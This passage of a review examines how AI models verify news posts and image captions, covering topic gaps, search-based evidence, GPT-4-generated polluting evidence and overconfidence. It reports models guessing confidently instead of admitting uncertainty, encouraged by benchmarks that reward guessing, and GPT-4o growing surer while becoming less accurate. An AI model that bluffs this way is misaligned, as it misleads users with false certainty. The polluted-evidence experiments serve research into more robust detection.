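Research on misleading charts has had the same problem. *The Perils of Chart Deception (2025)* points out that earlier tests often hinted in their instructions that a chart might be deceptive. Ordinary readers ask about a chart without suspecting anything. If a reader already suspects that the vertical axis is misleading, they have supplied the expert knowledge that the model was supposed to contribute.

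### Knowing the place

Local knowledge can fail in the same three ways. After the Minab strike, people asked Grok about photographs of rows of freshly dug graves. Grok told some users that the photographs were from Jakarta, Indonesia, and gave others a different explanation, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026). The photographs showed graves in Minab connected with the school strike.

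Rows of new graves look similar in many countries, and photographs of Jakarta's cemeteries circulated widely during the COVID-19 pandemic. That may be why Grok named the city, though its answers don't prove it. Someone from the area might have recognised the soil, the hills or the cemetery's layout. A date would have helped much less, because someone could use it to learn that a school had been hit and still not know what the local cemetery looks like.

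Maps and satellite images can supply some of this knowledge. *M4FC (2025)*, a multilingual collection of fact-checked images, includes a task in which a system is given a proposed location for a picture and has to check it using both. This resembles what the Minab investigators did, and comparing a street with one satellite image is easier than choosing among every street in the world. The system still needs a sensible location to check, and "Jakarta" would lead it to check the wrong map.

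### Which topics do models judge worst?

*Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026) compares eight topics using 6,798 text-only fake news articles. Language models wrote the articles, mostly starting from claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined. Each method of deception has the same mix of topics, so a difference between topics can't be explained by one topic containing more of the subtle fakes.

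The two strongest detectors, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1, did better on AI and technology and significantly worse on COVID-19 and public health. GPT-5.1 was also comparatively weak on local and community news, and Gemini 3 Flash was comparatively weak on politics and policy.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training data contain more about AI and technology, while local news and public health depend on regional context and expertise that the data may cover poorly. This is a conjecture, because they did not measure what was in either model's training data. It fits local news better than COVID-19, which has been one of the most written-about subjects since 2020. If training data do cause the errors on COVID-19, it may be because so much of the material is contradictory, outdated or false.

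Every article in the test is fake, so a model that tends to label technology stories as fake would score well on that topic even without any knowledge of technology. Testing real articles on the same topics would show whether a high score reflects knowledge or this tendency.

Detection rates depended heavily on the type of falsehood. At its medium thinking setting, Gemini 3 Flash caught about 95% of articles built around a false statement, but only 61–66% of those that slightly altered a true story. GPT-5.1 at medium effort caught about 88% of the first type and 46–52% of the second. A story with an altered detail is still plausible, so the model needs to have learned the correct detail in training or have some way to check it. Expert and local stories contain many such details, such as the dose in a drug trial or the name of a councillor.

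Results on posts with pictures also vary by topic. Li and Yu (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Model for Fake News Detection*, report scores by topic for seven detectors on FineFake, an English collection. All seven had their lowest or second-lowest score in the category "Con.", apparently short for conflict. Their F1 scores there were 9 to 13 percentage points lower than on entertainment. FineFake's categories do not control for how subtle the fakes are, so this gap could come from differences in the claims as much as from gaps in the detectors' knowledge.

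### Are some subjects simply harder?

A low score in a specialised field may mean that the field's claims are hard for everybody, or that the test is flawed. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, which compares nine text-only systems on AVeriTeC and three specialised collections. SciFact has biomedical claims written by experts, ClimateCheck has social media posts about the climate, and ClimateFEVER has climate claims with evidence from Wikipedia.

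The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the systems. AIC CTU won the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, and SANCTUARY came second. The word-frequency program and Longformer, a small language model, were trained on labelled examples from each collection and were given only the claim. Llama was not trained on these examples.

| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
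| Word-frequency program, claim only | 55.2 | 42.7 | 60.2 | 39.6 |
| Longformer, claim only | 57.5 | 46.1 | 61.8 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 64.0 | 47.0 | 53.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with evidence | 70.8 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
| SANCTUARY, with evidence | 70.9 | 70.2 | 37.0 | 44.6 |
| AIC CTU, with evidence | 60.6 | 56.6 | 39.7 | 45.2 |

Technical subject matter alone doesn't explain these results. SANCTUARY was about as accurate on expert biomedical claims as on general ones, but its accuracy fell to 37.0% on climate posts. The ClimateCheck claims were not hard in every sense, because a program that only weighs words got 60.2% of them right. It did so without knowledge of the climate, by learning which words tend to go with which label in that collection.

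Evidence is also harder to find when a claim uses everyday language and the evidence uses technical language. A ClimateCheck post might read "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast", while the evidence is a formal abstract about ice loss. Usmanova and colleagues measured the overlap between each claim and its evidence by dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both. The average was 0.047 for ClimateCheck, 0.087 for SciFact and 0.093 for AVeriTeC. SANCTUARY retrieved 65% of the relevant abstracts in its top five results on SciFact, but only 12% on ClimateCheck. Language is only part of the difficulty, because ClimateCheck also has 394,269 abstracts to search, compared with SciFact's 5,183.

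Giving a model the right evidence shows whether its errors come from missing facts or from other problems. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 55 ClimateCheck claims. It got 38 right from the claim alone, 33 with abstracts returned by a search, and 39 with abstracts chosen by human annotators. For most of the 16 claims it still got wrong, a missing abstract can't have been the main problem.

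Some of those 16 may have had the wrong label. Two Claude models reviewed 40 errors by various systems across the four collections, and both considered 38% of them labelling mistakes or debatable cases. One is a sarcastic post that "scientists proved global warming is fake news", which was labelled as if it were sincere. If the same share applied to Claude's 16 errors, about six would be doubtful. However, the two reviewers agreed on only 72% of the cases, and a person might be less inclined than a language model to decide that the system was right. Usmanova and colleagues advise against giving much weight to differences of less than about five points.

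A reasoning gap probably accounts for some of the rest. In their error analysis, models often failed to match an informal post to a formal abstract that made the same point, and answered that there was not enough information. Llama 3.1 70B had a different problem on ClimateFEVER: when given no evidence, it called more than 85% of the claims false, although fewer than 20% were. It appears to have associated climate claims with misinformation. The models in VeriTaS similarly tended to reject sound claims about recent news.

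The best test of the "harder claims" explanation would compare climate claims with other claims from the same collection. Usmanova and colleagues looked for climate claims in AVeriTeC and found six. SANCTUARY judged five of the six correctly (83.3%), compared with 70.9% on the whole test. If climate claims were harder, its accuracy on them should have been lower, but six claims are far too few to settle the matter.

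In M2-Verify, two experts who judged the same items without seeing the labels agreed on 79.6% of the general science items and 65.4% of the medical ones. Two people guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would agree about half the time, so the medical items were hard even for specialists. Yet all eight general-purpose models had a higher macro-F1 on medicine than on general science. Items that are harder for people are evidently not always harder for models, perhaps because models can use clues in the wording that a doctor would ignore.

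How hard a topic is also depends on the collection. Li and Yu's own detector did best on health in Weibo, a collection of Chinese posts, with an F1 of 0.966. On FineFake, its F1 for health was 0.793, below its average for that collection.

### What specialised detectors add

Ai and colleagues list performance across subjects among the field's open problems. One answer is to give a detector knowledge of each subject, as Li and Yu's RAMM does by looking up similar posts in its own labelled training set.

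RAMM uses these earlier posts in two ways. In the first, the language model Qwen3-Max summarises the story behind each post, and another program turns the summary into a vector. RAMM then blends the three closest stories on the same topic and the two closest on other topics into one vector, giving more weight to those it scores as most relevant. In training, it learns to represent a post by what the post shares with this blend. Two posts with different pictures and wording can then count as versions of the same false story, such as a claim of election fraud.

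The second way works more like an analogy. RAMM picks the training example with the highest average similarity to the new post:

score = (similarity of images + similarity of texts) / 2

It gives this example to the model together with the new post, and the model estimates the probability that the new post is fake.

Averaging image and caption similarity can favour the wrong example. Suppose the training set contains the Valencia flood photograph with its original caption, and RAMM is checking the Tarnbeck post, which uses the same photograph. The image similarity is 1, but the caption similarity is only, say, 0.2, so the score is 0.60. Another flood post with a similarity of 0.65 for both image and caption would rank higher, although the Valencia example is the one that shows the Tarnbeck caption is false.

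RAMM adds knowledge in the form of past posts and their labels. For Tarnbeck, it might retrieve earlier hoaxes about bursting dams, which would suggest that the story fits a pattern, but they would not show whether a dam stands above the town. RAMM also has no information about who owns Tomahawks unless a similar post happens to mention it.

RAMM's F1 was 0.959 on Weibo, 0.968 on Weibo-21, another Chinese collection, and 0.809 on FineFake. The best competing detectors scored 0.944, 0.947 and 0.797, so RAMM's gains were about one to two percentage points. But on FineFake, RAMM scored lower than IMOL, a competing detector, on health (0.793 against 0.809) and "Con." (0.734 against 0.750), two of the topics where expert knowledge should matter most.

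The retrieved posts help, but less than RAMM's design might suggest. RAMM's F1 on FineFake fell by 2.4 points without the single matching example, but by only 1.5 points when Li and Yu replaced 60% of the retrieved posts with random ones. Much of the performance must come from the underlying model and its training on the collection.

To test whether the gain transfers, Li and Yu left one or three topics out of the training data and then tested RAMM on them. RAMM still outperformed three other detectors on both Weibo and FineFake, which is some evidence of transfer between topics. But the omitted topics came from the same collection as the training data, so habits of writing and labelling could carry over. Training on one collection and testing on another would be more demanding, and SANCTUARY did badly in that kind of test on ClimateCheck.

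Further training on specialised images has a similar limitation. After training on M2-Verify's examples, Llama 3.2 11B gained up to 28.9 points in mathematics and 25.9 in physics. The training and test items came from different papers, but the same process made the false claims in both, so some of the gain may come from learning how that process alters claims.

Two models with earlier medical training did poorly on the same test. LLaVA-Med had a macro-F1 of 51.8% and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B had 60.0%, while all eight general-purpose models scored at least 65.8%. Both medical models are older than most of the others, which may explain part of the difference. HuatuoGPT-Vision's accuracy was 72.0%, slightly higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 71.3%, so its low macro-F1 seems to come more from strongly favouring one verdict than from lacking medical knowledge.

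## How far does searching for evidence correct the verdict?

Search roughly halved the error of most models in VeriTaS and corrected more than half of the wrong answers retested in RealFactBench, but many errors remained. Either the search had not found what the model needed, or the model had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. Missing knowledge does not explain the second kind of error. The XFacta collection helps to tell the two apart, because Xiao and colleagues gave the same models the same posts with different kinds of evidence.

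Xiao and colleagues compared the searches on the same 240 posts, 120 real and 120 fake, that they used to test models without evidence. The posts run to April 2025. The real ones come from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC, and the fake ones had been flagged by BBC journalists or X's Community Notes. The researchers matched the real posts to the fake ones by topic and by how the pictures looked, so a model could not score well just by distrusting posts about war.

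### Searching by caption, by picture and by question

A caption search can return text or images, and the model compares the images with the one in the post. A picture search returns the text of web pages that contain the same photograph. In the third method, the model writes questions about whatever seems doubtful, such as "Is there a dam above Tarnbeck?", then searches for answers.

The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy with Google searches, in percent. The last two columns cover only the fake posts with out-of-context images. Confidence is the average of the 0-to-100 scores the model gave with its verdicts.

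| Evidence | All posts | Real | Fake | Out-of-context images | Confidence on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 50.8 | 90.8 | 93.8 | 77.0 |
| Caption search, text | 87.1 | 97.5 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 84.0 |
| Caption search, images | 81.7 | 75.8 | 87.5 | 85.4 | 81.0 |
| Picture search, text | 77.9 | 70.0 | 85.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |
| Question search, text | 77.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 60.4 | 88.7 |
| Question search, images | 69.2 | 51.7 | 86.7 | 79.2 | 82.9 |

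Using the caption to search for text gave the largest gain. GPT-4o judged 56 more real posts correctly, but 17 fewer fake ones. As in VeriTaS, searching helped most with true news, which a model without search tends to reject because it is unfamiliar.

The 97.5% on real posts probably overstates how well the method works. Events that CNN or the BBC posts about usually have plenty of other coverage, so a search finds them easily even though Xiao and colleagues excluded the sites they had collected posts from. They also don't mention any limit on publication dates, so some of the evidence may have appeared after the posts.

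Evidence did not always improve accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' tests, although they conclude that every type did. GPT-4o did slightly worse with images found through its questions than with no evidence. The small model Qwen-VL-7B got 60.8% right without evidence and did worse with five of the eight searches they tried, including the caption search that had helped GPT-4o so much.

Accuracy also depended on the search engine. When DuckDuckGo replaced Google, GPT-4o's accuracy with caption search fell from 87.1% to 84.2% for text and from 81.7% to 76.3% for images. The checker that failed to find the building-site accident also used DuckDuckGo.

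### A true story with the wrong picture

Suppose that Tarnbeck's local paper reports both the flood and the broken dam. The post is sound only if the story is true and the picture belongs to it:

*p*(sound) = *p*(story true) × *p*(picture belongs, given that the story is true)

If the first probability is 50% and the second is 60%, the post has a 30% chance of being sound. The local report raises the first probability to nearly 100%, so the post's chance of being sound rises to about 60%. Higher confidence would require evidence about the picture, which the report doesn't contain. A model that answers "real" with 90% confidence has wrongly used the report's confirmation of the story as evidence for the photograph too.

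Xiao and colleagues give this as the reason why caption search hurt GPT-4o on fake posts, but it explains only part of the loss, though a large part. The percentages for out-of-context images correspond to 48 posts, of which GPT-4o judged 45 correctly without evidence and 37 with caption search. With caption search, it also judged about six fewer of the 56 posts with misleading text correctly, and three fewer of the 29 with generated or altered pictures, although some posts carry more than one label. For false text, a likelier problem is that the search finds pages repeating the falsehood. In one case the caption described its story as a possible "unconfirmed rumor", but GPT-4o still judged it true because a page of doubtful quality supported it. Removing untrustworthy sites from the results corrected that answer and raised overall accuracy from 87.1% to 88.3%.

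Searching with GPT-4o's own questions did the most harm. On out-of-context images, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 60.4%, or from 45 correct posts to 29, while average confidence rose from 77 to 88.7. GPT-4o had been underconfident before the search, but afterwards its average confidence was 28 points higher than its accuracy.

Most of the questions only paraphrased the caption, so they produced less precise searches for the same thing. Others were about the wrong detail. Confirming that there is a dam above Tarnbeck, for example, resolves the model's uncertainty but doesn't reveal that the photograph is from Spain. A person who checks one suspicious detail and finds it correct can make the same mistake.

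GPT-4o's tendency to call doubtful posts fake inflated the 93.8% figure. All eight searches lowered its accuracy on these posts, in part because they weakened that tendency. Xiao and colleagues therefore also look at confidence, and prefer picture search because it combined high accuracy with high confidence. But the question search produced even higher confidence and many more errors, so high confidence doesn't show that the evidence was useful.

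Picture search had a clear advantage on generated or altered images, where GPT-4o got all 29 posts right, compared with 26 without evidence. On out-of-context images, it was no better than searching for images by caption (40 correct against 41). After reading the answers, Xiao and colleagues still judged picture search the better method for these images because it often found the page the photograph had come from. Comparing pictures by eye revealed little more than a shared subject, such as a crowd in a street.

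### Keeping the picture and the story apart

A caption search checks the story, and a picture search checks the photograph. When GPT-4o received both sets of results at once, it judged 98.3% of real posts correctly but only 78.3% of fake ones. In one example, the picture search had found that the image came from another event, but the model missed this among the rest of the evidence.

Xiao and colleagues then had GPT-4o assess each kind of evidence in a separate call and combine its conclusions. It got 90.8% of the fake posts right, the same share as without any evidence, and 91.7% of the real ones, up from 50.8%. Overall accuracy was 91.3%. The evidence was the same as before, so the difference of 15 fake posts came from how the model processed it.

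The separate calls also led the model to reject eight posts labelled real. Some came from reputable outlets that had illustrated a story with a picture of a different event. Xiao and colleagues label such posts real because nobody meant to mislead, but they consider the model's strictness useful. A reader who wants to know whether the photograph shows the event would probably agree with the model.

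GPT-4o got 88.8% right on the 2,160 posts that were not used to choose the method. The method does not suit every model, since reading the evidence in separate steps lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 83.8% to 81.3%.

A more recent experiment suggests that separation can help because false text changes what a model reports seeing. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) paired pictures of abnormal scenes with false text written by Gemini, which made them test cases rather than real news posts. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% when it received the picture and text together. It scored 84.2% when one call described the picture without access to the text and a second call weighed that description against the text. Giving the first call the text as well lowered the score to 63.7%, so using two calls did not account for the whole gain. However, the best arrangement varied between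 models, and some read a picture better with text beside it.

If retrieved text has the same effect on news posts, a model should describe the Tarnbeck photograph, including the number plates, before reading any report of the flood.

### Pictures that illustrate a story indirectly

Evidence about a picture can also mislead. News organisations often use photographs that relate only loosely to the text, such as a picture of a bank for an article about interest rates. A search on that picture may find pages about the bank's architecture, which neither confirm nor contradict the article.

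Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *CMIE* using NewsCLIPpings, a collection of real news photographs paired with captions. Half of the pairs are genuine. For the rest, a program swapped in a similar photograph from another story. GPT-4o judged 83% of 7,264 pairs correctly with no evidence, and only 85% when it also received the titles of web pages showing the photograph.

The overall gain was small because the titles helped GPT-4o catch more of the mismatched pairs (86%, up from 76%) but also led it to accept fewer of the genuine ones (83%, down from 89%). Li and colleagues found that the model no longer examined how the photograph related to its caption and instead compared both with the titles. A photograph that legitimately but indirectly illustrates its caption fails that check. Some of the titles were also irrelevant, and the model had no instructions for ranking them.

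The CMIE system adds two steps before the verdict. GPT-4o first explains why the picture and text might appear together and scores the connection from 0 to 10. It then scores each page title for relevance to that explanation. The final call receives the explanation, the scored titles and a list of what Google's image recognition found in the picture. Accuracy rose to 87% with the explanation, 90% with the scored titles and 91% with the list.

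In one mismatched pair, the caption reports that schools such as Cleve House in Bristol want to keep playground games alive, while the photograph shows children with flags and a baton. GPT-4o alone accepted the pair because a photograph of children fits a caption about schools. LEMMA, an older system that searches with questions, confirmed that Cleve House exists and also accepted the pair. Searching by picture returned page titles about the baton relay for the 2014 Commonwealth Games, and CMIE used them to reject the pair correctly. GPT-4o also rejected it when given the titles without CMIE's extra steps, so this case is stronger evidence for searching by picture than for those steps.

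The explanation step is risky because a capable model can find a connection between almost any picture and any text. The model overrated the connection in 1,278 of the mismatched pairs (about 35%), though CMIE still caught 70% of these once it had read the titles. It would surely rate the connection highly for the Tarnbeck post, since the photograph shows a flood and the caption describes one. The verdict would then depend on whether the search traced the photograph to Valencia.

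### Working out where the picture came from

Human fact-checkers often establish what a photograph shows before they turn to its caption. *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) describes a system that follows this order. It collects captions from web pages with the same picture, looks for matching people and places in Wikipedia, and has a vision-language model describe the scene. The language model Llama 3 uses this material to fill in seven items: the picture's source, date, location, people, objects, event and the reason someone took it. If the date or place is missing, the system tries to infer it from the other items and Wikipedia. Llama 3 then compares the caption with the finished list.

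For the Valencia photograph, the list would give a place and a date that contradict the Tarnbeck caption. The list would still be useful if someone posted the photograph with a different caption.

The version with Llama 3 got 86.7% of the pairs right on NewsCLIPpings but only 58.2% on 5Pils-OOC, a collection of 624 pictures from real fact-checks, many of them from India and Ethiopia, each with one accurate and one false caption. On 5Pils-OOC, it caught 83.3% of the false captions but accepted only 33.0% of the accurate ones. Competing detectors did even worse there. AITR fell from 93.5% on NewsCLIPpings to 52.6%, close to guessing.

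Tonglet and colleagues then gave Llama 3 the true context instead of the context their system had worked out, and accuracy on 5Pils-OOC rose from 58.2% to 95.9%. This is close to an ideal test of whether good evidence removes the error. It suggests that the model could use the right facts about a picture and that the difficulty was in getting them.

The 95.9% is an upper bound, though. GPT-4 wrote the accurate captions from that same true context, so Llama 3 had to do little more than recognise a paraphrase, and it accepted 99.7% of them. The false captions are a fairer test because they came from real misinformation, and Llama 3 rejected 92.1% of those. The supplied context was also short and had no irrelevant pages, unlike search results.

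An examination of 200 cases from 5Pils-OOC supports the same conclusion. Wrong context items caused 57.1% of the errors and missing ones 36.9%, while faulty reasoning from a correct and sufficient context caused 1.2%. A third of the errors came from the recognition gap rather than from search, because the system matched the picture to the wrong Wikipedia entry, mostly for African and South Asian scenes. The system was also limited to the titles of the web pages it found, without their publication dates, to keep the comparison with other detectors fair, so a fuller search might have done better.

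People benefited from the context as well. Six students judged 90 new captions for 30 photographs. The three who later received COVE's context went from 34.4% correct to 85.6%. The other three received explanations from SNIFFER, a detector that points out inconsistencies, and went from 38.9% to 60.0%. Only the group with COVE's context did better than the 75.6% they would have scored by rejecting every caption, since 68 of the 90 were false. The photographs came from NewsCLIPpings, where COVE's context was much more accurate than on real misinformation.

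### What newer systems still fail to find

A public competition tested more recent models on the whole task of finding evidence and reaching a verdict. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 352 claims with pictures. A verdict counted only if the system had also found enough of the evidence that human fact-checkers used. The winner, HUMANE, ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 0.5455 out of 1. A system with Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.5369, and one with GPT-5.1 scored 0.3466.

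The scores followed the quality of the evidence more than the age of the model. HUMANE's evidence score was 0.54, and the GPT-5.1 system's was 0.33. Many documents supplied by the organisers were empty or contained only menus and cookie notices, so HUMANE fetched the pages again with a program that controls a web browser. This gave it 24.4% more text about the captions and 15.7% more about the pictures. Another team added Google Lens as a second reverse image search, because a single engine may find no page for a given picture.

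Cao and colleagues could not determine whether model-written questions improve a search. All the teams had a model write questions, but some didn't use them to find evidence, and nobody ran a systematic comparison. XFacta's results give some reason for caution, although they come from older models.

New claims were no harder for the best systems once they could search. HUMANE scored 0.73 on the 22 claims from after January 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge cutoff, and 0.53 on older claims. Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence about recent events is easier to find. With so few claims, chance could explain much of the difference, but the cutoff does not appear to have held the system back.

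All the systems did badly when the evidence could not settle a claim. On the claims labelled "not enough evidence", HUMANE scored 0, the best entrant scored 0.14, and the organisers' simple baseline scored 0.19. There were only about 21 such claims.

Not every low score means the verdict was wrong. The program that scored the evidence agreed only weakly with human judges (a correlation of about 0.31 on how much of the reference evidence a system had covered), and it may have rejected some good evidence for differing from the reference. A score of 0.55 is therefore not directly comparable with 88.8% accuracy on XFacta.

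### When the evidence is false or beside the point

The web also contains fabricated pages. To simulate this, Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating GenAI-powered Evidence Pollution for Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection*, had GPT-4 write short texts that supported each caption, refuted it or described the main person or thing it mentioned. They also used an image generator to make variations of the post's picture, then mixed the generated texts and images with the evidence from the web.

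The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent on NewsCLIPpings and on VERITE, a collection of real and out-of-context pairs from fact-checking sites.

| Evidence | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE |
|---|---|---|
| From the web only | 87.27 | 77.53 |
| With generated images added | 82.48 | 68.64 |
| With generated text added | 79.02 | 67.42 |
| With both added | 77.72 | 64.29 |
| With both, and a warning in the prompt | 83.50 | 66.03 |
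| With both, after re-ranking and cross-checking | 88.00 | 75.44 |

GPT-4o lost 9.55 points on NewsCLIPpings and 13.24 on VERITE when the evidence included texts generated by GPT-4. The test was severe because GPT-4 wrote these texts for the captions being checked, and in NewsCLIPpings they outnumbered the texts from the web. Even when only a quarter of the evidence was generated, SNIFFER's accuracy fell by 7.63 points.

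The mistakes often resembled those that ordinary caption searches cause. One photograph of the tennis player Tim Henman at a funeral was paired with a caption about the politician Nick Clegg campaigning in Oldham. SNIFFER rejected the pair when it was given web pages about the funeral. After Yan and colleagues added generated texts about Clegg in Oldham, it accepted the pair, even though it still recognised Henman. A truthful report of Clegg's visit could have had the same effect, because SNIFFER was wrongly using information about the story to judge the photograph.

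The most successful remedy addresses that error by keeping only the texts that best match the picture and the images that best match the caption. For the Henman photograph, this ranked a sentence about him among the mourners first. The system then checks whether the picture fits the text most similar to the caption. GPT-4o's accuracy on NewsCLIPpings was slightly higher than with web evidence alone, so the method probably helps with ordinary irrelevant pages as well as invented ones.

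Judging evidence by its source worked less well. Keeping only pages from the million most popular websites lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on NewsCLIPpings from 77.72% to 76.90%. The filter kept social networks, where anyone can post, and removed small local news outlets, which may be the only ones reporting from a place like Tarnbeck.

Generated evidence also misled people. Yan and colleagues had 20 participants judge ten false posts, and 41.84% of the judgements that were right at first became wrong after the participants read the generated evidence. The participants recognised only 29.83% of the generated texts as generated.

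Evidence can make a verdict worse even when it isn't false. In *SAFE-MR*, Ni (2026) took 600 posts from XFacta, NewsCLIPpings and VERITE and changed the evidence but not the posts. The table compares an ordinary detector with SAFE-MR, which Ni trained to ignore irrelevant additions and to detect when important evidence is missing. The figures show accuracy in percent when each had to answer every time.

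| Evidence | Ordinary detector | SAFE-MR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| Three quarters of the key evidence removed | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Distracting evidence added | 69.4 | 78.5 |
| Conflicting evidence added | 68.3 | 76.4 |
| Misleading evidence added | 69.8 | 78.2 |
| None | 63.5 | 64.3 |

Adding distracting material hurt the ordinary detector almost as much as removing three quarters of the evidence it needed. The decisive evidence was still there when the distracting material was added, so the detector was failing to use it well. Distraction hurt SAFE-MR only about half as much. With no evidence, SAFE-MR did hardly better than the ordinary detector, so its training had improved how it used evidence rather than what it knew. Both detectors are much smaller than GPT-4o, and Ni altered the evidence artificially, so the sizes of these losses may not carry over to chatbots with live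 search.

In this test, even bad evidence was better than none on average over many posts. A system also has to decide for each post whether a search is worthwhile.

### Looking for contradictions instead

A detector could avoid these problems by looking for contradictions within the post instead of searching. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, give the example of the headline "Donald Trump wins the football award", which combines a president with a prize for footballers. They had language models label about 14,000 manipulated posts with the two elements that clash and where each comes from. They then trained two small vision-language models to represent the clashing elements as more distinct from each other and to name the conflict in their answers.

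To test this on recent news, Shen and colleagues collected 100 fake posts from social media, most of them about events in 2025. CORE got 74% right, while three older detectors got 44%, 48% and 52%.

Every post in that set was fake. A program that always answered "fake" would have scored 100%, so CORE's 74% measures only the share of these fakes it caught, not how many true posts it would wrongly label fake. The detector with 44% may have been worse at finding contradictions, or just more likely to label any post true.

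Results are more modest on tests that include true posts. Shen and colleagues trained the detectors on 3,000 examples from three of four collections and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this until each collection had been the test set. CORE beat the best of the older detectors by 8 to 17 percentage points, which is good evidence that the training helped, but its accuracy was only 57% to 63%. By Xiao and colleagues' counts, about 66% of the posts in DGM⁴ and 70% of those in MMFakeBench, two of the four collections, are fake. If the test sets have the same proportions, always answering "fake" would have beaten CORE's scores of 57.3% and 62.6%, respectively. On NewsCLIPpings, where half of the pairs are genuine, CORE scored 60.3%.

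The method also depends on the model's knowledge, because about a third of the labelled conflicts involve facts about the world, and a model can't notice a conflict with a fact it never learned. It helps little when a post is consistent, as the Tarnbeck post may seem until someone finds the original picture.

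## Why does the model sound sure when it is wrong?

Studies measure overconfidence in different ways. Some count how often a model answers when it could have declined. Others use the confidence figure the model writes, or the probability it gives to the word it chooses, which users don't normally see. A model can write that it is 60% sure after choosing the word "false" with a probability of 0.99.

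Experiments show that changing training rewards changes how often a model guesses, that false text can overturn a correct reading of a picture, and that a model's stated confidence often stays the same when the preceding reasoning changes. None of these experiments used news photographs. Two other explanations rest mostly on inference: that public leaderboards made today's models overconfident, and that models reject posts for their style.

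### Tests that reward guessing

Suppose a test has 100 posts, and a model knows enough to judge 60 of them. If it declines to answer the other 40, it gets 60 right and none wrong. If it guesses true or false on those 40, it gets about 80 right and 20 wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would score the guessing model about 20 points higher.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, and that tuning models to such tests teaches them to guess. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric may still rate a partly invented answer higher.

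Their proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. An answer that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only when it is more than *t* sure. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) With that penalty, the guesser's score falls to 80 − 20 × 3 = 20, while the cautious model still has 60.

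OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini did slightly better, but it made almost three times as many errors. If a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 3 and declining scored 0, o4-mini would score −201 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −56. Both would have scored higher by declining every question.

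The incentive to guess is especially strong with news verdicts, because a guess between true and false has about a 1 in 2 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 365 for a guessed birthday.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Scoring may explain why a model doesn't decline, but not why it has a wrong answer to give. Kalai and colleagues trace the wrong answers to the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. They compare writing a valid statement with sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A language model can do the sorting too, by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If it sorts badly, it will also write errors:

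error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and invalid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training text. Ordinary training tends to make δ small.

For birthdays, |*V*| / |*E*| is small too, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. No pattern links a name to a date, so a model cannot identify the right date unless it was in the training data. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data can be used to estimate how many are missing. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage, even if its training data contain no errors.

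A model also can't infer from general patterns whether a dam broke above Tarnbeck on a given morning. But the result is weaker for verdicts, because the factor of 2 in the formula drops to 1 when a question has only two possible answers.

The theorem doesn't make invented answers inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards some answers over others, and less well calibrated afterwards. This suggests that reinforcement learning harmed calibration, but the comparison doesn't show which part of that stage was responsible.

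### Do models guess because training rewards it?

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a direct test on text questions, in which the small model Qwen3-8B received further training that gave an admission of uncertainty the same point as a right answer. Before that training, the model rarely declined to answer. Afterwards, it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

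After the new training, the model's right answers fell slightly, from at most 22.3% of all questions to about 18%, but it also gave far fewer wrong answers. It could have earned full marks by declining every question, but it didn't. This compares the model before and after the new training, so other effects of that training may have contributed.

Other text-only experiments support the same conclusion. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for declining to answer reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that specially trained models declined more often on a hard mathematics test as the stated risk threshold rose, while leading commercial models adapted more slowly.

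These results show that rewards can produce or reduce guessing, but not that leaderboards caused the guessing in commercial models. OpenAI's summary says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed influence is indirect, through developers using test scores to choose their data and training methods.

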